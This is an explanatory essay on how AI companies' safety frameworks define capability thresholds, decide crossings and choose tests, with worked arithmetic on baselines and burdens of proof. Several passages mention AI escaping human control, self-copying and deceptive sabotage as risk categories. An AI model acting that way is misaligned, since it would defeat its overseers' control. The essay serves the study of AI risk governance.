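# Why AI companies read similar risk thresholds differently

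## How capability thresholds work and who decides that one has been crossed

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Most of the companies that train the strongest models publish one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common concerns were that models could help people make biological weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so make every other danger arrive sooner.

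For each risk it worries about, the company describes a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. The company plans to have stronger safeguards in place before it releases a model that has reached a threshold, and sometimes before it develops the model further. These safeguards include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Most thresholds contain no numbers, and the company that built the model decides whether it meets the description.

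### From a threat to a safeguard

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. Companies already differ at this stage over which paths they take seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a causal path by which AI could bring about the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build tests that track it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from its list in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. Google, by contrast, has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it marks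 as exploratory.

The company derives the threshold from the threat model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to enable someone to cause severe harm. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk and "Critical" for those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

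Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean giving a novice the model and waiting to see whether they built a weapon. Companies instead use proxy tests, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the ability. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that indicates the model may have reached the capability threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or a round of expert probing. Google sets alert thresholds, which are meant to go off before a model reaches the Critical Capability Level. An alert requires Google to look more closely, but it may reset the alert if the closer look suggests that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. Anthropic names no decisive tests or scores. It explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot presently give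 highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The company then makes the threshold decision, a formal judgment that the model has, has not, or may have crossed the threshold. Test scores inform this decision but don't settle it, as all three companies admit. OpenAI describes "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

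OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model it was then preparing for release. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it isolated the test environments, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September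 that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

For a Critical model, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. Much of the work on Astra was still paused in mid-August, but training and testing that met the new security requirements continued. The last step also requires judgment, because someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough for work to resume.

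### The frameworks and their versions

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the framework's first version to 17 May 2024. The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

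METR had counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, manage risk in other ways. The table shows the seven frameworks that matter most here. Its entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 survey.

| Company | Framework | Names of the levels | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
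| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability or usage thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High, Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
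| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high, critical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
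| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Quantitative thresholds | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

("Misaligned" AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

These documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own, five of them in 2026. The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't, so a finding that a Claude model has crossed a threshold no longer commits it to everything it believes should be done at that threshold.

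Google's version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists separate assessments against the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's text, the Preparedness Framework, is older. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework because it had decided that models like Astra needed a broader approach, but two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the existing version. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

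The remaining four companies take different approaches. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, a test that is hard to meet if other tools would work as well. Microsoft prefers qualitative levels because they leave it flexibility while the science is young. xAI and the smaller company Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, and METR identifies them as exceptions for doing so. Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds are closer in form to Google's levels.

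### Who makes the decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the risks from its models and must discuss whether any threshold has been crossed. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who looks after the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it.

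The same officer proposes changes to the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and approves deployment decisions. As checks on this role, the board of directors must approve policy changes, and at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

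At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. Its recommendations go to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who makes every final decision and can act without the group. That person also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can overturn them.

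The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Google's framework does not identify the person or committee that judges whether a Gemini model has reached a Critical Capability Level. If a model has reached one, "the appropriate governance function" has to find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released externally. Google says it has allocated responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, but does not list them.

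At all three companies, the people who interpret the threshold answer to the company that wants to release the model. If they find that the model has crossed it, the company may have to delay the release, restrict access and adopt expensive security measures. The Astra decision shows that companies do sometimes publicly conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. But because they have an incentive to conclude otherwise, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has interpreted vague wording carefully or in its own favor.

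### Different texts and different readings

When two companies reach different decisions, the simplest explanation is that their policies set different thresholds. OpenAI's policy has a Critical level for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's has no threshold for them. For automated research, OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold requires either a model that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. A model could easily meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's, even if the two companies agreed about every fact.

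The two companies' thresholds are more alike for biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI asks whether it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic relevant background who want to create a known threat. Both describe roughly the same person, though their wording differs on details such as which tools that person is assumed to have without the model. Neither company specifies how much help is enough to cross the threshold, so with identical evidence, one could decide that its model had crossed it and the other that its model had not.

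Ambiguous wording can also lead people to read the same threshold differently. In February 2026, Anthropic described its research threshold partly in terms of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could refer to what AI systems can do or to how productive researchers are. In April, Anthropic reworded the passage to clarify that it meant progress in capabilities.

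Companies with different texts could make their decisions more consistent by agreeing on common wording. That would do little for companies that already use similar words but apply them differently. They would need shared tests, worked examples or a common judge. It is hard to tell from published decisions which problem explains an inconsistency, because each company mostly judges its own models with its own tests, and what looks like a difference in interpretation may be a real difference between the models. The most informative comparisons are between companies that use similar wording and have published enough of their evidence to show where their reasoning differs.

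## What the wording of a threshold leaves open

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, with its phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", is one sentence long. The full wording, which the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces, compares that assistance with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anyone who applies that sentence to a real model has to settle several questions before reaching a yes or a no. Most other companies' thresholds raise the same ones:

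- How much help is enough?
- Who is getting the help, and how much skill, time and money do they have?
- What could they have done without the model?
- Does the threshold apply to the model itself or to the product with its safeguards?
- Is it enough that the model could help, or must serious harm be likely to follow?

OpenAI answers the third question and part of the second, and other companies answer different ones.

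Changing "or" to "and" can also change which models meet a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic set its threshold at models that could significantly assist people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Its July 2026 policy refers to helping them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. Under a literal reading, a model that helped with production but not deployment would meet only the earlier threshold. Anthropic may not have intended this difference, but readers can't tell from the text alone.

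### How much help is enough

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also leave the amount of help open, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Microsoft too writes "meaningful", while Amazon writes "material" and Google "sufficient". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and criticises these qualifiers as open to subjective interpretation. It warns that a company could keep redefining "meaningful" as its models improve, and so never reach the point at which it has to act.

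Google's wording differs a little from the rest. In the September 2025 version of its framework, help with cyberattacks is "sufficient" if it leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This specifies what the help must be sufficient for, but the reader now needs to know how much harm counts as severe.

Some companies have used numbers. Magic counts a model as dangerous if it makes finding new software flaws, or breaking critical infrastructure, at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key tasks in a cyber operation. It later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues describe the reasons as unknown. Google once said it would be concerned if, for example, AI research progressed at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The September 2025 version of its framework refers only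 to "historical rates". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) records this change.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for interpretation. To decide whether an attack has become ten times cheaper, Magic has to know how much the attack cost before and for whom.

### Who is getting the help

OpenAI and Anthropic describe slightly different beginners. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A software engineer fits Anthropic's description but may not fit OpenAI's, because "relevant" could reasonably mean some training in biology or chemistry. Anthropic also includes groups, whose members can divide the work and make up for gaps in each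 other's expertise.

Google's threshold for these weapons refers to "low to medium resourced" actors, which describes their means and not their education. A poorly funded team that included an experienced microbiologist would fit Google's description but would be too skilled to fit the other two.

For cyberattacks, Microsoft's High level concerns a "low- to medium-skilled actor", and Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled" one, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks doesn't mention a user. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a threshold for automating attacks on well-defended targets refers to what a model can do for a novice or for an expert. They argue that a company that assumes a novice may underestimate what the model would do for a professional.

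Time and money matter as much as skill. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes wording from October 2024 in which Anthropic assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The current threshold for known weapons gives neither a budget nor a deadline. For novel weapons, Anthropic is more precise. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether the model could replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a world-leading group of perhaps a few hundred.

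It isn't obvious which choice of actor makes a threshold easier to cross. An expert may need little help, and a complete beginner may fail in the laboratory however good the advice is. If a model helps most with people somewhere between the two, a company that considers only beginners will reach a reassuring conclusion that doesn't hold for a graduate student.

### What they could have done without the model

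How much uplift a model provides depends on the baseline, meaning the tools a person is assumed to have already. OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves out ChatGPT and everything released since. In 2024 Anthropic used "2023-level online resources", which may or may not include the chatbots available online in 2023. Its 2026 threshold for novel weapons is clearer because it gives "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example. The 2026 threshold for known weapons states no baseline.

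Other companies compare a new model with what is available now. Microsoft's comparison includes "currently available open-weights models", which anyone can download and run. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Meta has the most demanding test, under which a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

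An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that people with a basic science education attempt a difficult laboratory task that stands in for one step towards a weapon. The share who complete it is 5% with web search, 8% with AI models from 2023, 18% with a rival company's current model, and 20% with the company's new model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Increase | Ratio |
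|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 20% | 15 percentage points | 4 times |
| AI models of 2023 | 8% | 20% | 12 percentage points | 2.5 times |
| A rival's current model | 18% | 20% | 2 percentage points | 1.1 times |

The new model performs equally well in every row. A company that uses OpenAI's baseline would find that the new model quadruples people's chance of success, and would have trouble calling that insignificant. A company that uses its rival's model as the baseline would find an improvement of two percentage points and could plausibly conclude that the new model adds little. With Amazon's wording, the first row applies if "existing tools" exclude other companies' models, and the third applies if they include them.

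Whether an increase counts as "significant" also depends on both the baseline and how the reader defines the word. Someone who takes it to mean at least double would say yes in the first two rows, but someone who takes it to mean at least triple would say yes only in the first. A statistician might say yes in the third as well, because in statistics a significant difference is one that chance is unlikely to explain, however small it is. A trial with 10,000 participants could well find a significant difference between 18% and 20%.

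The result also depends on when a company releases its model. When the rival released its model, the best earlier tools in the example gave a success rate of 8%, and the rival's model more than doubled that rate. If both companies compare their models with the best one already available, the rival may have to conclude that its model crossed the threshold, while the second company, whose model is more dangerous, does not.

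### Comparing a model with its rivals

The third row measures marginal risk rather than absolute (total) risk. Companies can bring marginal risk into a decision at two points, which are easy to confuse.

Meta and Microsoft consider other available models when they decide how dangerous their own models are. OpenAI has a fixed baseline for its biological threshold, but it may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model at the same level without comparable protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body to which these companies belong, describes the conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the relaxation would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Here too, someone has to decide what counts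 as a meaningful increase. Google can likewise lower its recommended security if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models.

The case for these provisions is serious. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps expensive safeguards may lose customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic further argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 leaves out changes in the world since then, some of them unrelated to AI.

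*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies compare their risks with those of rivals: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper accepts marginal risk as a sensible measure in general but objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

To justify weaker safeguards on these grounds, a company has to show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, and a rival may keep its safeguards secret. Relaxing safeguards could raise the total risk because an attacker might not know that the rival's model is so capable, might find it hard to switch, or might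 get further by using both models together. Some harms also grow with every additional user. The number of models matters too. If one badly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

Even accurate comparisons could let the risk build up. Continuing the example, suppose four more companies release models with success rates of 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%. Each model raises the rate by two percentage points, so each company can call its contribution small. Together they raise it from 20% to 28%, against 5% with web search. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all six companies, calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

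Williams and colleagues describe a possible risk and do not report a case in which a company weakened its safeguards for this reason. But their argument suggests separating the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold from the decision about which safeguards to use. If the company uses a fixed baseline for the first decision, the public learns how dangerous the model is, and the company can still argue that its rivals' conduct should affect the safeguards. A company that includes rivals' models in the baseline may never announce that its own model has crossed the threshold.

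Anthropic's current policy partly makes this separation. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is limited. If marginal risk is part of its reason for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

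### The model or the product

Companies usually sell a model with filters, account checks and monitoring around it. A threshold could apply to that product or to the model without its protections. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds in terms of what a model could enable if the company deployed it without additional safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 wording, which referred to "full model access", fits that description. A good reason to judge the unprotected model is that users sometimes get around filters, and a thief who copied the weights could remove them.

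According to a passage quoted by Williams and colleagues, Microsoft considers "potential system-level mitigations", along with social and institutional factors, when it determines whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Meta considers how it plans to release the model, whether as a closed service, to a limited group or with downloadable weights.

Suppose 20% of people in the example can complete the task using the new model without filters, but only 6% can with them. A company that judges the unprotected model could announce that it has crossed the threshold and that its safeguards are adequate, while a company that judges the product could announce that the model is below the threshold. Both might release the same product, so a list of which companies have crossed which thresholds can be misleading. Filters also affect the baseline. If the rival's model has them too,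 the public may not be able to get the help that produced its 18% result, in which case the new model adds more than the third row suggests.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on which tools it has. A model that can only write text may be harmless in a test and dangerous once it can run programs, scan networks and keep working for days. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model", and when explaining its decision on Astra, OpenAI described what the model could do "with the right tools and access", but OpenAI itself decides which tools are the right ones.

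One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use the model. It covers potentially misaligned AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility, without training a new one.

### What a model can do or what harm would follow

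A model meets OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons if it can give the specified help, whether or not anyone intends to build a weapon. Google's threshold also includes the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which requires Google to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach opposite conclusions. One might decide that its model had crossed the threshold because it gave novices the necessary help. The other might agree that its model gave this help but expect so few people to attempt an attack that the additional harm would not be severe. The second company's conclusion could also change while its model stayed the same, for example if a terrorist group began recruiting scientists or if defenders repaired the flaws that the model could exploit.

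A threshold based on harm requires a company to track changes outside the company, but few frameworks provide for this. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of twelve companies at 10% or less for monitoring changes in external risk, such as attackers' abilities. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and Meta received 25% for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time.

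Thresholds based on ability also have a weakness, because large harms do not always require impressive abilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that companies concentrate too much on novel and extreme attacks and could overlook gradual changes to common ones. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. A model that only made phishing messages more convincing and cheaper to produce might do enormous damage without inventing any new kind of attack.

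Many texts mix the two approaches. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about an ability, but the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google defines its Critical Capability Levels partly by harm. xAI gives one of the few concrete figures: more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A reader can learn from this which events xAI wants to prevent, but not how likely such an event must be before the company considers the risk too high.

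### How much the frameworks specify

The missing probability is part of a wider gap that Stelling and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, tried to measure. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

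Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the criteria asking for things that no company has written yet.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is prepared to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. This helps explain why words like "significant" are so hard to apply. A company that had stated how much risk was too much could work out how much help would create that risk.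 Without such a figure, each reader has to decide how much risk is too much.

The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a brief document. A framework can also earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. Some of the marks for risk tolerance depended on whether a company had sought outside guidance or justified departures from industry norms, which has little to do with clear wording. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. They did not test whether different people reading the same threshold would reach different decisions, but they did establish that the published texts lack most of the information needed for a predictable decision.

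### Why a company might prefer broad wording

Companies can reasonably defend broad language on the grounds that nobody knows exactly what the next dangerous model will be able to do. When Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, in October 2024, it explained that such tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious about abilities that turn out not to matter. It had already seen the second problem in its original policy, which required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not justify them.

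A precise threshold can also leave out real dangers. One of Meta's cyberattack scenarios is the automated takeover of a company network that is fully patched and follows best security practices. A model that could break into thousands of badly maintained hospital networks would not fit that description. It would probably fit Microsoft's broader one, which covers "highly disruptive or destructive cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure". Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, but they also warn against tying them to a few narrow scenarios.

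When a threshold's wording is flexible, outsiders can't predict what a company will do. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and says it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. Stelling and colleagues think that whether flexibility is worth this drawback depends on the framework's purpose. Open wording may suit a document that helps staff learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, but it suits a public commitment much less well, because regulators and customers need to know what would count as breaking it.

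Companies have good reason to describe possible harms broadly, because future dangers are uncertain. That uncertainty is a weaker reason to leave out the baseline, or the attacker's time and budget, since a company can state these without narrowing the range of dangers it covers. For example, Anthropic could add a 2023 baseline to its threshold for known weapons, as it has for novel ones, without changing which weapons the threshold covers.

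## Choosing the tests and deciding how much evidence is enough

Even if a company's threshold specified the attacker, the baseline and the amount of help, its staff would still have to turn it into tests. They would have to pick a threat scenario, find measurable tasks that stand in for it, decide which scores are worrying, draw out the model's full abilities and combine the results. The company would then have to decide how sure it needs to be before it acts. Two careful teams can make different choices at any of these points. The differences show up, if anywhere, in the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and threshold decisions.

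### From a sentence to a result

A team choosing tests first needs a threat scenario, and the frameworks that METR compared describe quite different ones for biological weapons. Meta considers small groups with low or moderate skills who carry out complex laboratory protocols, and well-resourced experts who scale up production. Magic describes a non-expert who makes a pandemic agent with the model's help. The team also needs to judge which parts of the scenario are difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card treats severe harm as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In its December framework, xAI (2025) listed the steps it considers critical, including planning, getting around supply controls, and laboratory methods.

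A team that thinks novices mostly lack knowledge will test what the model knows, while one that thinks they lack practical skill will want to watch people follow the model's advice in a laboratory, which is much slower and more expensive. A reader can usually tell from the tests listed in the system card which view the team took, or which one it had the budget to test.

The choice of proxy tests can matter just as much within a single scenario. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives results for that model and its predecessor on several biology tests, including these four:

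| Test | Task | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| LAB-Bench practical questions | Everyday laboratory and research skills | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding the main mistake in a laboratory protocol | 87.0% | 79.6% |

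xAI concluded that the gain in potentially dangerous biological ability was limited, and pointed to the small rise on the virology test. A team that had run only one of the four tests could have reported progress, decline or almost no change.

A score also means little until someone decides what score would be dangerous. Suppose specialists average 60% on a virology test. One team might set its threshold there, because a model that matches a specialist could probably advise a novice. Another might choose 90%, because a weapons project that solves only 60% of its problems will fail. A model that scored 67% would be above the first threshold and below the second. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored below the "safety thresholds" in its framework. But the framework, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), contains no such figures, so readers can't tell whether Grok's score of 67.4% was close to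 the limit.

### How hard to push the model

Researchers call drawing out what a model can really do "elicitation". A model may refuse a dangerous question it could answer, or fail at a task it could complete with better tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore required staff to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. Staff also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, expert prompts and software that lets the model work through a long task.

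Testers still have to judge how much effort is realistic. If a model completes a task in 10% of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will report 10%. A team that allows ten, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The more relevant figure depends on how easily an attacker could identify the successful attempt. An attacker given ten ways to break into a computer can simply try them all, but one given ten laboratory protocols might need months to find the one that works.

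System cards often reveal this choice in details that are easy to miss. xAI tested Grok 4.6 without its usual safeguards in biology, as a careful reader would want. But it reported those results at "high" thinking effort, although the model also has an "xhigh" level. The extra effort raised the score on a test of electronic design from 53% to 60% and made almost no difference on one of computer-aided design. The card doesn't show how it would have affected the biology results.

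People find better ways to use a model after its release, so a test result that is reassuring at first may not be six months later. Anthropic asked its staff to forecast how far scores would rise before the next full round of tests, but described these forecasts as informal. A full round was due when a model's performance had improved as much as it would from using four times the computing power in training, or when six months' worth of better techniques had accumulated.

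### Combining the results

Teams that agree on every test result may still draw very different conclusions from them. Suppose a scenario has four steps, and novices with the model's help succeed at them 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% of the time. One team might report that the model gives strong help with three of the four steps. Another might multiply the figures and report that only about 10% of novices would complete the whole chain. A third might point out that a group could hire someone for the last step, which would raise the success rate to about 50%.

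A good system card explains how the company got from the scores to the decision, the step that companies find hardest to specify in advance. xAI says only that its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence suggests but doesn't prove that a model has crossed a risk threshold, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold. Read literally, that wording doesn't require Amazon to act on a strong suspicion.

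Anthropic's 2025 policy instead required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period with models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold. In this approach, precautionary activation, a company applies the safeguards without concluding that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026, before it had concluded that the model met its Critical threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

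The amount of evidence required can also vary within one policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer has a general rule for unresolved cases. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems for which it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so modest evidence is enough. A model meets the threshold for automated research if Anthropic "determines" that one of two conditions holds. That sounds more demanding, but one of the conditions also refers to what is plausible. For known biological and chemical weapons, the threshold describes an ability but doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the model has it.

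"Cannot rule out" also needs interpretation. Nobody can reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, so in practice the phrase must mean that the probability is above some small figure. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the word "unlikely", which one reader might take to mean below 30% and another below 1%.

### What it costs to be wrong

Simple arithmetic shows why reasonable companies might choose different burdens of proof. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the harm from a false alarm, in which a company applies strict safeguards to a model that hasn't crossed, causing delays, lost sales and frustration for scientists whose legitimate questions the filters block. Let L be the additional harm expected from a missed crossing, in which the model has crossed and the company leaves the safeguards off.

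If the company applies the safeguards, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because it wastes C only if the model hasn't crossed. If it leaves them off, the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose two companies look at the same tests and agree there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the risk threshold. Company A thinks a missed crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Company B thinks the reverse.

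| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (C) | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of a missed crossing (L) | 9 | 1 |
| Acts when the probability is above | 10% | 90% |
| Expected cost of acting at 30% | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Expected cost of not acting at 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Company A activates its safeguards and Company B doesn't. An outsider who saw only the two announcements would probably think the companies disagreed about the model.

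Company B's figures could be reasonable even when the harm is a catastrophe, because L depends on how likely the catastrophe is once a model has crossed the threshold, and it may still be very unlikely. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. If releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack, L is $100 million and the company should act once it is more than about 9% sure that the model has crossed the threshold. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, L is $1 million and the company should wait until it is about 91% sure. Testing the model can't establish which of these chances is right, since they depend on how many people want to carry out an attack and how capable they are.

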